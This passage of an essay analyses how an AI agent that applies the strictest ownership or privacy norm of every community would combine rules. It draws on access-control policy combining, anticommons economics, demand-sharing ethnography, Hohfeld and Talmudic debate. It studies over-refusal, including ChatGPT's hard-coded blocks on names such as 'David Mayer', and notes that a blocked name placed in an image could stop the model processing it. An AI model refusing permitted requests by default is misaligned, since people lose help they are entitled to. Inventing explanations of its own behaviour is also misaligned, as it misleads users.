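Mistakes add up in the same way. Language models are much more accurate about some communities' norms than others, so an agent will sometimes infer a prohibition that doesn't exist. If it makes this mistake for one community in a hundred, independently, and checks the norms of 100 communities, it will refuse about 63% of the acts that all of them allow. Overlooking a real prohibition does less damage, because the agent will still refuse if it identifies the same prohibition in another community.

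### One refusal against many permissions

Computer security has long had a procedure for combining rules in this way. Access control software decides whether a person or program may open a file or use a service, and it often has to consult several policies with different authors. Li, Wang and colleagues (2009), in *Access Control Policy Combining*, analyse XACML, a widely used language for such policies. An XACML policy can permit a request, deny it, not apply to it, or return "indeterminate" if there is an error. Under the combining method called "deny-overrides", a request is denied if any policy denies it, however many others permit it.

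*Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0* (2026), a draft successor to XACML from the standards body OASIS, gives the method as a short program. The program goes through the policies one at a time and returns "Deny" as soon as it meets a denial. An agent could likewise check whether each community allows the act in question, without computing the whole intersection. It could refuse after a single lookup if the first community forbids the act, but it would have to check every community before allowing it.

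Deny-overrides is easy to confuse with a rule that permits a request only when every policy permits it. The two give the same answer when every policy covers the request, but can differ when one doesn't. Li and colleagues call the second rule simple and intuitive, and point out that XACML could not express it. The table shows how four methods combine two policies.

| The two policies | Deny-overrides | Permit unless someone denies | Permit only if both permit | Amazon's rule for AI agents |
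|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both permit | permit | permit | permit | permit |
| One permits, one denies | deny | deny | deny | deny |
| One permits, one is silent | permit | permit | deny | permit |
| Both are silent | no decision | permit | deny | deny |

When deny-overrides gives no decision, the surrounding software has to choose whether to allow the request. Li and colleagues describe one type of XACML enforcement that denies the request in this case and another that permits it. "Permit-unless-deny", a separate method in the OASIS draft, always returns either permit or deny, and it permits whatever the rules don't mention. It is the closest match to the strictest-rule default, provided that a community's permitted set also includes whatever its rules don't mention.

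Counting silence as refusal works when the list of possible acts is short. *A Rigorous Framework for Specification, Analysis and Enforcement of Access Control Policies* (Margheri, Masi and colleagues, 2016) models a European system that lets a pharmacist in one country fill a prescription written in another. The model forbids every action it doesn't explicitly authorise, so a pharmacist may read prescriptions but not write them. A household robot can't work like that, because few communities have an explicit rule that a guest may use a spoon. If the robot waited for all of them to adopt one, it would have to refuse the guest a spoon.

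The rule in the table's last column is already in commercial use. In *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), Amazon's cloud division, AWS, announced a system that intercepts an agent's requests to use a tool, such as one that issues refunds, and checks them against a company's policies. According to AWS's documentation, the system denies requests by default and allows one only if at least one policy permits it and none prohibits it. Applied to ownership norms, this would let the robot lend the drill if one community expressly allowed it and the others had no rule. But the robot would have to refuse any act so ordinary that no community had made a rule about it.

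Software can also leave a question open when a policy doesn't address it. *Axis-Aligned Semantics for ODRL* (2026) describes a way to compare policies one dimension at a time, using a web standard for expressing permissions, prohibitions and duties. The method reports a conflict if the two policies' ranges on any dimension don't overlap. If nothing conflicts but only one policy limits some dimension, it reports "unknown". An agent could treat "unknown" as a reason to ask somebody. Li and colleagues describe a similar option, called weak consensus, for policies that openly disagree. It permits a request when some policies permit it and none denies it, but reports a conflict when policies disagree, whereas deny-overrides would refuse the request. For the cousin's request, a robot using weak consensus could tell the household that customs differ and let a person decide.

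An agent will also have to act when it isn't sure what a community's rule is. XACML's deny-overrides method for combining whole policies treated any error as a denial. In an example from Li and colleagues, one policy permits a request, and a second contains a rule that could only ever permit it, but the software hits an error while checking whether that rule applies. XACML denied the request, although neither policy forbade it. Li and colleagues propose working out the answer for each possibility and treating the result as uncertain only if the answers differ. The OASIS draft tracks whether a policy could have denied the request if the error hadn't occurred, and would permit the request in their example. For an agent, this means that uncertainty about a community's rule matters only if the rule might prohibit the act. If silence counts as permission, not knowing whether the community expressly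 allows the act or has no rule about it is no reason to refuse.

The comparison with software has limits. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* describes an analysis tool that compares two sets of policies and reports whether one is equivalent to or more permissive than the other, which amounts to testing whether one permitted set contains another. The tool is useful because people misjudge how permissive policies are. In one example, an extra condition looks like a restriction but allows more discounts because it narrows an exception. In another, one policy permits refunds under $100 for gold customers and a second forbids refunds under $500 for gold and platinum customers, so gold customers get no small refunds. The tool detects the conflict, and the company can correct the policies because it wrote them, in a formal language, whereas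 no administrator can amend customs about drills when they combine badly.

Independent parties sometimes accept the strictest of their rules. Chernov cites AWS Clean Rooms, where several organisations analyse data together under the most restrictive control any of them has set. But those organisations chose to take part, and each contributes its own data. Most communities on an agent's list have no stake in the particular drill or salary.

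### A hundred vetoes

The default gives each community on the list a veto. Heller (1998) studied the effect of similar vetoes on property in *The Tragedy of the Anticommons*. He asked why many storefronts in Moscow stood empty while street kiosks in front of them were full of goods. His explanation was that the storefronts were an anticommons, in which several owners can each exclude others from a scarce resource and nobody has an effective privilege of using it. When too many people hold a right to exclude, the resource is prone to underuse, whereas a common pasture is prone to overgrazing.

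Buchanan and Yoon (2000), in *Symmetric Tragedies*, turned this into a model of a village car park. The value of a space falls in a straight line as more cars use the lot, from *a* when it is empty to zero at *Q*₀ cars. A single owner earns the most by charging *a*/2, which half of *Q*₀ cars will pay. Now suppose that one person sells green permits, another sells red ones, and every driver needs both. If the red permit costs *r*, the green seller earns the most by charging (*a* − *r*)/2, and the red seller reasons in the same way. Both settle on *a*/3, so drivers pay 2*a*/3 in total and only a third of *Q*₀ park. With *n* sellers, the number of cars is

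*Q*(*n*) = *Q*₀ / (*n* + 1)

With 100 sellers, about 1% of *Q*₀ would park, and the sellers together would earn about 4% of what a single owner could.

This formula doesn't carry over to the default, because communities don't sell permission to an agent. In one respect that makes the default worse. The permit sellers want customers, and would all gain by agreeing on a lower total price. *The Tragedy of the Anticommons*, a later essay in The Wealth of the Commons, observes that close-knit owners can sometimes organise to overcome the problem. But a community whose custom forbids lending tools has made no offer that anyone could accept, and it will never hear of the cousin's request. Buchanan and Yoon acknowledge that some officials may not want money for a permit, and that no compensation will move "genuine" zealots. They conclude that bargaining may then help much less than their model implies.

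A good reply to the anticommons objection is that a right to exclude is meant to give the owner a veto. The owner of a drill may leave it in a cupboard for ten years, and a cousin who needs one has no grounds to complain that it is underused. The reply is stronger for privacy, since keeping a salary secret from the neighbours doesn't waste it the way leaving a shop empty wastes the shop. Buchanan and Yoon themselves concede that regulators with the power to block development have prevented some projects that would have destroyed value. If the main danger is that an agent gives away what isn't its own, some underuse may be acceptable.

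But the reply justifies a veto only for the person who holds the right. The drill has one owner, and the neighbour's salary concerns mainly the neighbour. The default gives every community on the list a veto over both, including communities whose customs were only ever about their own members' drills. Suppose the owner lands, reads the robot's message and answers that the cousin can use the drill. The robot still has to refuse if any community on the list forbids ever lending tools to guests. Ownership, as Buchanan and Yoon describe it, includes the right to let others use a thing as well as to keep them out, and the default overrides the owner's decision to lend.

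## When one community requires sharing and another protects exclusive rights

When an agent applies the strictest rule from every community, it can be left with no permitted action, because some ownership norms forbid refusing. In certain communities it is wrong to refuse food to someone who asks for it, while in others it is wrong to take food without asking. An agent that follows both kinds of norm may be unable even to refuse a request. Access control software can always refuse, since none of its policies forbid denying a request, though denying a legitimate one may lose the company money.

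### Asking for what one can see

Anthropologists have described norms that require sharing most fully among people who live, or until recently lived, by hunting and gathering. Widlok (2021), in *Sharing*, defines sharing as allowing others access to something valuable, and adds that the giver does not necessarily initiate the transfer or want it. In *Demand Sharing*, Peterson (1993) observed that foragers prize generosity, yet much of their sharing follows a demand rather than an unprompted offer. He named this common form "demand sharing".

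In the communities Widlok describes, people have a right to ask for things, often things the holder would like to keep, and a person who is seen to be able to give finds it morally hard to refuse. Fred Myers, who studied the Pintupi of Australia, learned this from a Pintupi man called Jimmy, who asked him for cigarettes despite having some of his own. When Jimmy found out that Myers had given all of his away, he gave Myers the ones he had.

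James Woodburn, who studied the Hadza of Tanzania, insisted that this kind of sharing is different from exchanging gifts. A gift can raise the giver's status and leave the receiver in debt, whereas sharing tends to prevent both. *Sharing* (Widlok, 2013) reports Woodburn's view that such sharing neither rests on specific duties to kin nor creates long-term commitments. It can include everyone present, even a visiting anthropologist. In such a community, the cousin who wants the drill might have a claim because he is standing in the kitchen, regardless of kinship.

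These communities do have property. Pintupi foragers acquired specific rights to the fruit and small game brought back to camp by gathering the food, through kinship, or by belonging to a particular stretch of country. These rights did not settle who would eat what, so people negotiated at length and could lose patience. Aboriginal English calls nagging, excessive requests and pretended need "humbugging".

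People also hide things to avoid sharing them. Jimmy taught Myers to dodge requests by putting some of his supplies out of sight, and initiated Hadza men reportedly try to keep some meat for themselves, not always with success. According to Widlok's earlier article, people mainly value sharing by others. The duty to give is strongest once other people can see that there is something to give, so the holder can influence it by controlling what they see. Keeping a drill in a closed cupboard instead of on the wall, for example, may prevent the question of sharing it from coming up. A robot that has to answer truthfully when a guest asks what tools are in the house can't use this method, which is the main way people in sharing communities hold on to their belongings.

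How people share can also differ from the norms they describe. Schnegg (2015), in *Reciprocity on Demand*, studied food transfers in north-western Namibia, where the local norm lets people demand food from anyone and they typically get it. In practice, people often asked their neighbours, and the resulting networks were highly reciprocal, much like ordinary exchange. An agent that learned this norm from interviews would conclude that people could demand food from anyone. If it learned only by watching who gave food to whom, it might miss the duty to give when asked.

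### Forty-four years of change

Sharing norms also change, sometimes within one lifetime. *A 44-y perspective on the influence of cash on Ju/'hoansi Bushman networks* (Wiessner and Huang, 2022) compares two surveys of people's possessions. In 1974, Polly Wiessner asked 51 Ju/'hoansi adults in Botswana to bring out everything they owned and say where each item had come from. She repeated the survey in 2017 and 2018 with 150 people across the border in Namibia, recording 5,465 possessions.

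In 1974 the average Ju/'hoansi adult had 15 partners in a system of gifts and mutual help called *hxaro*. Some partners lived 200 km away, and 69% of people's possessions had come through *hxaro*. By 2018 few people knew about it except from stories. Gifts exchanged with distant relatives or people outside the family had fallen from 23% of all gifts to 1%. The comparison is inexact because the two surveys took place in different countries with different recent histories, but it is reasonable since the Ju/'hoansi on both sides of the border had shared these institutions.

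Gifts differ from sharing on demand, and the figures on cash are closer to the cousin's case. Between 2020 and 2022, Wiessner's Ju/'hoan colleagues recorded how 188 people spent a recent payment. In 67 cases (36%), the recipient shared none of it. People with government salaries shared 7% of their pay, while people who had harvested and sold Devil's Claw, a medicinal plant that families gather together, shared 25%. Debt had become a reason to refuse requests. Pensioners who owed money to a shop could decline most requests except those from children and grandchildren, and salaried workers who bought furniture on credit had nothing left to give.

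Wiessner and Huang attribute the change partly to how much the giver loses. A hunter with a large animal loses little by giving some of the meat away, but someone who gives away a banknote loses as much as the receiver gains. Under the new convention, people decide how to spend their own cash and share only after meeting their family's needs and wants. Wiessner told the University of Utah that the shift was a move away from "having to share most of what you have".

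The Ju/'hoansi do still share meat from large game, and most people present can join a "tea and sugar party" until the pot is empty. Vehicle owners give lifts but don't lend their vehicles, and people may use someone else's phone if they pay for the call. If the cousin came from a community like this one, the robot might have a duty to hand over the leftovers but not to lend the drill. The entry "this community requires sharing" would be much too coarse for the agent's list, and an entry based on the classic ethnographies would be decades out of date.

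### No act that satisfies both

The robot has the drill, and the owner is still on the plane. Suppose the cousin's community does require people to share tools. Whoever has the drill must hand it over on request, and making a relative wait for permission counts as a refusal. The owner's community forbids lending without the owner's agreement.

| What the robot does | Owner's community | Cousin's community |
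|---|---|---|
| Hands over the drill | forbidden | required |
| Refuses | allowed | forbidden |
| Messages the owner and waits | allowed | forbidden |

When one community requires sharing and another protects exclusive rights, no act is allowed under both communities' rules. A duty to share can create this conflict even if the agent considers only two communities. Considering only the communities linked to the act doesn't help, because both are linked to it.

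The robot would have some leeway if the cousin's norm were milder and a delay would be only a slight insult. A sensible person would probably message the owner, apologise and accept that the cousin would be slightly insulted. But that requires comparing how serious the two wrongs are, and the strictest-rule default provides no way to do so.

The word "strictest" causes the trouble, because a rule is strict on somebody. The American legal scholar Wesley Newcomb Hohfeld set out the standard analysis of this in 1913. He argued that lawyers used the word "right" for several different relations between two people. In one of them, now usually called a claim, one person's right is another person's duty seen from the other side:

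*A* has a claim that *B* do something ⇔ *B* owes *A* a duty to do it

Hohfeld called a different relation a privilege, which means only that a duty is absent:

*A* has a privilege to do something ⇔ *A* owes *B* no duty to refrain from it

When *A* has a privilege to do something, *B* has what Hohfeld called a "no-right", meaning *B* has no claim that *A* refrain from doing it. *B* may still be free to interfere. If the cousin has only a privilege to use the drill, he does nothing wrong by picking it up, but the owner does nothing wrong by locking the cupboard first. If the cousin has a claim to use it, the owner has to hand the drill over.

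Applied to the drill, Hohfeld's pairs show that each community's rule is strict on one person and protects another.

| | Owner's community | Cousin's community |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the claim | the owner | the cousin |
| What the claim is | that nobody take or lend the drill without asking | that whoever has the drill hand it over on request |
| Who bears the duty | the cousin, and the robot | the owner, and the robot acting for the owner |
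| Whom the rule is strict on | the person who takes | the person who holds |

People who own a lot will tend to see the owner's community as the strict one, because it limits what others may do with an owner's things. Someone raised in the cousin's family could see that community as lax, because it lets a person with a full fridge send a hungry relative away. Neither community is stricter in a way that settles what the robot should do, and counting duties doesn't help because each community imposes one.

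Hohfeld's scheme also includes a relation called a power, the ability to change other people's rights and duties. The owner has the power to release the robot from its duty by saying yes, but can't use that power while on the plane.

Hohfeld's distinction between claims and privileges also shows when the default works. If one community forbids an act and another gives people only a privilege to do it, refusing breaks neither rule. The default fails only where the second community gives the asker a claim against the agent or the person it acts for. The ethnography suggests that demand sharing lies between these cases. The asker has something close to a claim once everyone can see that the holder is able to give, but the holder keeps a privilege to hide this.

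### A neighbour's income

Communities differ in which information they share, just as they differ in which things they share. The Mbendjele, central African foragers, happily share most personal items but sell songs and rituals, according to Widlok. Professionals in industrial countries may share the inside knowledge of their trade but keep their salaries private. Countries also have different laws about disclosing income.

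Norway's tax administration publishes searchable online lists of most taxpayers' net income, net wealth and tax. Users must log in to search, and since 2014 taxpayers have been able to see who looked them up. Sweden has no such log. Its tax agency's decisions on income tax are public documents, so the agency must release them to anyone who asks. The Freedom of the Press Act, part of Sweden's constitution, generally bars authorities from asking who wants a document or why. Germany's Fiscal Code, by contrast, requires officials to keep taxpayers' data secret, and an official who reveals it without authority can go to prison for up to two years.

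Sweden and Germany both apply the GDPR, but they can differ on whether a person's taxable income is secret. Article 86 of the regulation lets member states reconcile data protection with public access to official documents. A developer that adopted the GDPR as its single strict standard would therefore still not know whether to treat taxable income as secret.

In the example of the user who has moved abroad, the former country could be Norway or Sweden, and the country where the user and the neighbour now live could be Germany. At first this looks like the drill again, with one country requiring openness and the other secrecy. Hohfeld's pairs show that it isn't. Swedish law puts the duty to disclose on the tax agency. A member of the public has a claim against that agency and a privilege to read what it releases, but no claim against a commercial assistant, which may decline to look up anybody's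 income without breaking Swedish law. So the strictest-rule default does give an answer in this case, which is to decline. (There would be little to look up anyway, since the neighbour pays tax in Germany.)

Norway logs searches of the list, so a user who searches it accepts that the neighbour may find out. If an assistant repeats a figure from its training data or from somebody else's search, the neighbour does not find out about the request. In terms of contextual integrity, the information type, subject and recipient are the same, but the transmission principle has changed. Even an open country's law therefore does not straightforwardly support giving the user the figure this way.

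The contradiction returns if the agent works for the tax office. Suppose the Swedish and German authorities buy the same AI system to answer public enquiries, and its developer has set it to follow the strictest rule among its main markets. Someone asks the Swedish office for the assessed income of a named person in Malmö. The German rule requires the agent to refuse, but if it does, the Swedish authority breaks its own law and denies the caller a constitutional right. An assistant that owes the caller nothing could refuse the same request without breaking either country's rule, but an agent acting for an authority with a duty to disclose cannot.

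### When one state orders what another forbids

Companies sued abroad have faced this kind of contradiction for decades. In 1980 a light aircraft built by two French state-owned companies crashed in Iowa, and the people injured sued the companies in an American federal court. American procedure requires each side to produce relevant documents when the other asks. French law makes it a crime to disclose commercial or technical documents for use as evidence in foreign proceedings, unless a treaty allows it. The companies therefore had a duty under American law to give the plaintiffs documents that French law prohibited them from handing over.

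In *Société Nationale Industrielle Aérospatiale* (1987), the US Supreme Court held that the French statute did not take away an American court's power to order the documents to be produced. It left lower courts to consider the facts of each case, the interests of the two countries, and how well the treaty on taking evidence abroad would work. France has occasionally enforced its prohibition. In 2007 its Court of Cassation upheld a €10,000 fine on a lawyer who had sought information in France for use in American litigation.

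Applying the strictest rule would not help an AI agent in charge of the company's records, because sending the documents could break French law and withholding them could break the American order. One law restricts disclosure and the other restricts concealment, so it makes little sense to ask which is stricter. The judges instead weighed the interests behind the two laws. They also had a treaty under which the company can sometimes satisfy both countries by sending the documents through an official channel, but no such treaty covers the case of the cousins and the drill.

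### The stringencies of two schools

Rabbis long ago considered whether a person should combine strict rulings from different schools. The Talmud, the central collection of rabbinic law and debate, records many disputes between two early schools, Beit Hillel and Beit Shammai. A teaching in the tractate Eruvin, reproduced in Hadran's *Eruvin 6*, allows a person to follow either school, but only by accepting both its lenient and its strict rulings. Under this teaching, someone who picks the lenient rulings of both schools is wicked, and the verse "The fool walks in darkness" from Ecclesiastes applies to someone who picks the strict rulings of both.

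The case that prompted the discussion was an L-shaped alley in the Babylonian town of Neharde'a. Residents could carry things in an alley on the Sabbath only if they had closed or marked its ends in the right way, and two authorities, Rav and Shmuel, disagreed on two points:

| Question | Rav | Shmuel |
|---|---|---|
| Does an L-shaped alley count as open at both ends? | yes (stricter) | no |
| Does an alley open at both ends need a door? | no, a frame shaped like a doorway is enough | yes (stricter) |

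The town followed the stricter answer to each question and required doors, which neither Rav's rulings nor Shmuel's would have required. Rav would have accepted a frame, and Shmuel would have treated the alley as closed at one end. The strictest-rule default produces composite rules like this one.

The Gemara, the part of the Talmud that discusses earlier teachings, also defends the town in two ways on the next page, in the translation on the online library Sefaria. Rav Naḥman bar Yitzḥak argued that the residents had followed Rav all along, because Rav thought a frame was legally sufficient but would not have ruled so publicly. Rav Sheizvi's defence, which is more useful here, was that a person should avoid combining two stringencies only where they contradict each other. Whether a bent alley counts as open and whether an open alley needs a door are separate questions, so the town could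 be strict about both.

Rav Sheizvi's example of a real contradiction concerns a spine with a missing vertebra. Beit Shammai held that a spine counts as incomplete when two vertebrae are missing, and Beit Hillel held that one is enough. The same dispute affects two areas of law. A complete spine from a human corpse makes people and objects under the same roof ritually impure, whereas an incomplete one does not. An animal with an incomplete spine counts as fatally injured, and nobody may eat it even after proper slaughter. With exactly one vertebra missing, the schools' rulings come out as follows:

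| One vertebra missing | Beit Shammai: still complete | Beit Hillel: incomplete |
|---|---|---|
| Does a human spine make everything under the roof impure? | yes (stricter) | no |
| May people eat the animal? | yes | no (stricter) |

Someone who takes the stricter answer in each case has to believe that a spine missing one vertebra is complete when it is human and incomplete when it is a cow's. Newman (2013), in *Eruvin 2*, gives the medieval commentator Rashi's explanation of why such a person is a fool and not especially pious: there is one argument based on one reason, and the person does not follow that reason to both of its consequences.

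An agent could make the same mistake about property. Suppose a bicycle has stood unused in a shared hallway for a year. In one community it still belongs to the neighbour who left it there, so nobody else may ride it. In another it has become common property, so the neighbour may no longer sell it. An agent that always applied the stricter rule would stop the other residents from riding the bicycle and the neighbour from selling it. It could obey both prohibitions, but together they assume that the neighbour both owns the bicycle and doesn't own it.

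The vertebrae and drill cases therefore involve different kinds of contradiction. A person can both treat the room as impure and leave the meat alone, so only the reasons for the two strict rulings conflict. In the drill case, the robot can't do what both rules require. Defenders of the default can fairly answer the conflict of reasons by saying that the agent takes no view on who owns the bicycle and is only being careful while the communities disagree.

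The Gemara accepts something like this answer. Rabbi Akiva once picked citrons on the first day of the month of Shevat. One school started the new year for trees on that day and the other on the fifteenth, and the two years called for different tithes, one to be eaten in Jerusalem and the other for the poor. He set aside both. When a later rabbi raised this against Rav Sheizvi, the Gemara replied that Akiva was unsure which date Beit Hillel, one of the two schools, had taught, and acted strictly both ways because of that doubt, not to satisfy both schools. An agent that doesn't know which community's rule applies is in a similar position. But Akiva could follow both rules because he had enough fruit for two tithes, while the robot can't both lend its only drill and keep it in the cupboard.

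### Whether doing nothing is safe

The main reply, which has the advantage of simplicity, is that an agent can always decline, so only prohibitions should count. The default then applies a community's norm if it forbids the agent to give, take or reveal something, and ignores the norm if it requires the agent to do so. Refusing is always permitted under this version, so at least one option always satisfies every norm that counts, and the robot keeps the drill.

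Jewish law again comes closest to a worked-out version. *An Inclusive Oath to Annul a Mitzva*, a lesson from Yeshivat Har Etzion, discusses a person who swears not to eat matza, unleavened bread, all year, although a commandment requires everyone to eat it on the first night of Passover. The medieval commentator Nahmanides held that the oath and the commandment both bind, and that the practical principle "sit and do not act" then applies, so the person doesn't eat the matza. In a Talmudic passage in Sefaria's *Balancing law and human dignity*, the rabbis likewise treat a case of refraining from action as special and decline to draw a general rule from it.

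Nahmanides's principle supports the reply less than it seems to, because duties to act still count under it. As the lesson explains, the principle works on a different level from the two obligations and only determines what a person should do once they conflict. The duty to eat matza remains, and the lesson adds that someone who follows the principle is still "certainly not behaving properly". On this model, the robot could keep the drill, but it would have to recognise that it had wronged the cousin, and perhaps apologise or make it up to him. A default that excludes duties to share from the start would give the robot no reason to do any of this.

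But the same legal tradition also holds that a positive commandment pushes aside a prohibition, a principle described in Torah In Motion's *Yevamot 4*. A man ordinarily may not marry his brother's wife, but the duty of levirate marriage can require him to marry his brother's widow. Commentators found this puzzling, since breaking a prohibition generally seemed worse than neglecting a duty. One explanation, which the Steinsaltz Center (2011) attributes to Rabbenu Nissim Gaon, is that each prohibition has a built-in exception for cases where it conflicts with a positive commandment. A member of the cousin's community could likewise say that "don't take what isn't yours" was never meant to cover a relative who asks for the drill. The Talmud's rules for commandments don't settle questions about tools, but they show that a legal system can take prohibitions very seriously and still let duties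 override them in some cases.

Sometimes doing nothing breaks both rules. The Har Etzion lesson describes someone who has sworn to spend every night on an activity that leaves no chance to eat matza. Doing nothing on Passover night would break both the oath and the commandment to eat matza, and the lesson leaves open what the person should do. Agents will face cases like this because they often have custody of things. If one law requires a company to send a file to a court and another requires it to delete the file, an agent violates both by leaving the file where it is.

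It can also be unclear what counts as doing nothing. So far the robot has been holding the drill, so the cousin could get it only if the robot acted. If the drill is instead on an open shelf and the cousin reaches for it, the robot has to act to stop him. Widlok notes that holders often share this way, by not preventing others from taking something. If the owner's community forbids the robot to lend the drill but doesn't expect it to guard it, standing still satisfies both communities. If the owner's community does expect the robot to guard the drill, standing still breaks the owner's rule. Either way, a principle of inaction favours whoever already has a hand on the drill, who may not be the owner.

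*Passive omission is preferable* defends inaction by arguing that a person needs a reason to act and, without one, simply doesn't act. That seems right where nothing favours acting, but the cousin's need for the drill and his community's norm both favour it, while the owner's claim is a reason against it. These reasons cancel out, leaving the robot with no overall reason to act, only if they are about equally strong, and the default was supposed to spare the agent from having to work that out.

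So counting only prohibitions does give the agent an answer again, but only by ranking exclusive rights above duties to share, and the two communities disagree about that ranking. The opposite default would count only duties to share, so an agent would hand over whatever any community on its list would require a holder to give. This policy also avoids contradictions between owners and askers, and it is simple to state and audit. A developer who grew up in the cousin's family could honestly call it the strictest rule anywhere, since it applies the strictest rule on holders. Most owners would object that it gives away their property because of customs they don't follow, and the cousin has the same objection to a default that counts only prohibitions.

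A defender could try to justify siding with the owner on grounds other than strictness. A preference for reversible actions wouldn't help, because it would favour lending the drill, which the cousin can bring back. A better reason is that the robot works for the household and has no authority to give away a member's property while that member can't be reached. Many people would find this convincing, and it may well be the right answer for the drill. But it supports following the owner's own norm, and it gives no role to the other communities on the list. If the owner had grown up in the cousin's family and kept its customs, the same argument would support handing over the drill.

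## What the default costs in needless refusals

Most of the time an agent can refuse without breaking anybody's rule, but the person who asked then goes without help. Over-refusal means declining or withholding help where no applicable norm forbids it. Suppose everyone in a family eats whatever is in the fridge. A robot over-refuses if it keeps the leftovers from a cousin because a community on another continent would require the owner's permission. An agent that follows the default will sometimes do this, so the case for the default depends on how these refusals compare with the violations it prevents.

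### How likely a violation has to be

Suppose an agent can't tell for certain whether an act would break a norm that applies. Let *p* be the probability that it would, *V* the cost of the violation and *R* the cost of a needless refusal. If the agent acts, the expected cost is *pV*. If it refuses, the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*R*, because the refusal is needless only when no applicable norm forbids the act. Refusing is the cheaper choice when

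*pV* > (1 − *p*)*R*

which rearranges to

*p* > *R* / (*R* + *V*)

| Cost of a violation compared with a needless refusal | Refuse when the chance of a violation exceeds |
|---|---|
| the same | 50% |
| 5 times as high | 17% |
| 20 times as high | 4.8% |
| 100 times as high | 1.0% |
| 1,000 times as high | 0.1% |

A developer who thinks that giving away someone's food is 20 times as bad as needlessly withholding it should have the robot refuse whenever the chance of a violation is above one in 21, or about 4.8%. That threshold is already cautious, because at exactly one in 21 the robot turns down 20 harmless requests for every violation it prevents.

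Under the default, the agent refuses whenever any community on its list forbids the act, however small *p*, the chance that this community's norm applies. If the ratio stays at 20 and *p* is 1%, then over 100 such requests the default prevents one violation, which is as bad as 20 needless refusals, and causes 99 needless refusals. Under the strictest-in-the-world version, the community often has no connection with the act, so *p* is practically zero and the threshold for refusing has to be practically zero too. No finite *V* gives a threshold of exactly zero, so the default makes sense only if no number of needless refusals could add up to one violation.

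The view that one wrong mug outweighs any number of refusals is hard to hold consistently. Hashimoto and colleagues' system identified owners correctly 99% of the time in a simulated home, but even a robot that accurate would occasionally hand somebody the wrong mug. On this view, the robot should never touch a mug.

Short lists do much better. If an act is linked to *n* places, one of which forbids it, and each is equally likely to be the place whose rule applies, then *p* is 1/*n* and refusing is right when

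*V* > (*n* − 1)*R*

With three places, the default is justified if a violation is more than twice as bad as a needless refusal, which seems true of most leaked secrets. With 100 places, a violation has to be more than 99 times as bad. Adding places also gives the agent more occasions to refuse, since fewer actions are allowed in all of them.

*R* can also be large. A guest who has a severe allergic reaction and asks for the owner's adrenaline pen could die if the agent refuses. But where the agent can ask the owner before acting, *R* may shrink to the harm from a short delay, which lowers the threshold for caution.

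One could object to the whole calculation when the veto is the owner's own, but not when it belongs to a community with no member involved. *V* falls on the owner and *R* on the person asking, and a right is supposed to protect its holder from having their interests weighed against other people's convenience. The reply to the anticommons objection has the same limit.

### The names ChatGPT would not output

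A company usually hears about violations because the victims complain. Needless refusals leave fewer traces, but one kind became very visible in late 2024, when users discovered that ChatGPT could not output the name "David Mayer". According to 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'*, including the name anywhere in a prompt, even in the middle of a conversation, produced an error message and ended the chat. Users soon found five more names that did the same. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) traced the errors to a hard-coded filter that stopped the model's output before it reached the user. Developers who used the same models through OpenAI's programming interface had no trouble with the names.

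The table draws on those two reports and on The New York Times' *Why Wouldn’t ChatGPT Say This Dead Professor’s Name?* (2024) and Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names*.

| Blocked name | Who it refers to | Known complaint or request |
|---|---|---|
| Brian Hood | an Australian mayor | threatened to sue OpenAI in 2023 over a false bribery story |
| Jonathan Turley | a law professor at George Washington University | wrote in 2023 that ChatGPT had invented a sexual harassment claim against him |
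| Jonathan Zittrain | a law professor at Harvard | none; he says he never asked for exclusion |
| David Faber | a news anchor at CNBC | none |
| Guido Scorza | an Italian data protection official | posted about using the GDPR to have ChatGPT's data on him deleted |
| David Mayer | many people, including a theatre historian who died in 2023 | none |

Hood's case has the clearest history. ChatGPT had described him as guilty in a bribery affair that he had exposed, and Fortune (2023) reported that his lawyers gave OpenAI 28 days to correct the errors. Ars Technica says OpenAI agreed in April 2023 to filter out the false statements, and its reporters noticed by the middle of that year that ChatGPT stopped when it reached his name. Turley never sued. He writes in *Ghosted by ChatGPT* (2024) that OpenAI never contacted him and seemed to have dealt with a false story by erasing its subject.

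An OpenAI spokesman told The New York Times that the company doesn't comment on individual cases, and that ChatGPT may sometimes withhold information about people to protect their privacy. The company said one of its tools had flagged the name "David Mayer" by mistake. It removed that block by 3 December, but the other five stayed in place.

Many users guessed that the blocks came from erasure requests under the GDPR, which lets people ask a company to delete their personal data. The guess is most plausible for Scorza, who sat on Italy's data protection authority (Garante Privacy, *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024*, 2024) and had posted about such a request. But OpenAI has not confirmed that an erasure request led to any of the six blocks, and there is no known complaint in Zittrain's or Faber's case. When The Independent asked ChatGPT about the cause, its answer mentioned "privacy concerns"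 (*ChatGPT is refusing to say five things*), but that is poor evidence. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, warns in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) that models often give confident explanations of their own behaviour which can only hint at the real cause.

This kind of filter matches text, so protecting one David Mayer also blocks mentions of all the others. Ars Technica gives the example of a teacher who wants help sorting a class list that includes a David Mayer. A David Mayer who wanted help with his own CV would have had the same problem. If a thousand people share a name, only one of them has a valid claim and users mention all of them equally often, a given mention has a one in a thousand chance of being about that person. By the threshold above, blocking the name is worthwhile only if a violation is more than 999 times as bad as a needless refusal.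 Name matching had already harmed the theatre historian, whose travel was disrupted and payments frozen because a Chechen rebel on a terror watch list had once used "David Mayer" as an alias. OpenAI wouldn't say whether this had anything to do with the block.

Strangers could also exploit the filter. Riley Goodside, an engineer at Scale AI, put "David Mayer" in barely legible lettering in an image, and ChatGPT stopped when it processed the image. A website owner could have used a blocked name to keep ChatGPT from reading a page.

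Not everyone the filter supposedly protected wanted it. Turley asks whether there should be a "right to be known" alongside the right to be forgotten. Hood had a claim, in Hohfeld's sense, that OpenAI not spread a false story about him, and the company met it by withholding all true information about him as well.

Blocking a name was partly a substitute for correcting an error. The Decoder describes a complaint by the privacy group noyb on behalf of an anonymous public figure, who had asked OpenAI to correct or delete false personal information. OpenAI refused. Blocking prompts containing the name was possible but too cumbersome as a lasting solution.

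OpenAI has since described a more selective procedure in *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT*. People identify the specific information they object to and link to the chats where it appears. Reviewers then weigh its accuracy, its sensitivity and the person's role in public life against freedom of expression and the public interest. This is much closer to comparing *V* with *R* than blocking a list of names was. The page doesn't mention the blocked names, and OpenAI doesn't appear to have announced what happened to the remaining five.

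### Photo descriptions for blind people

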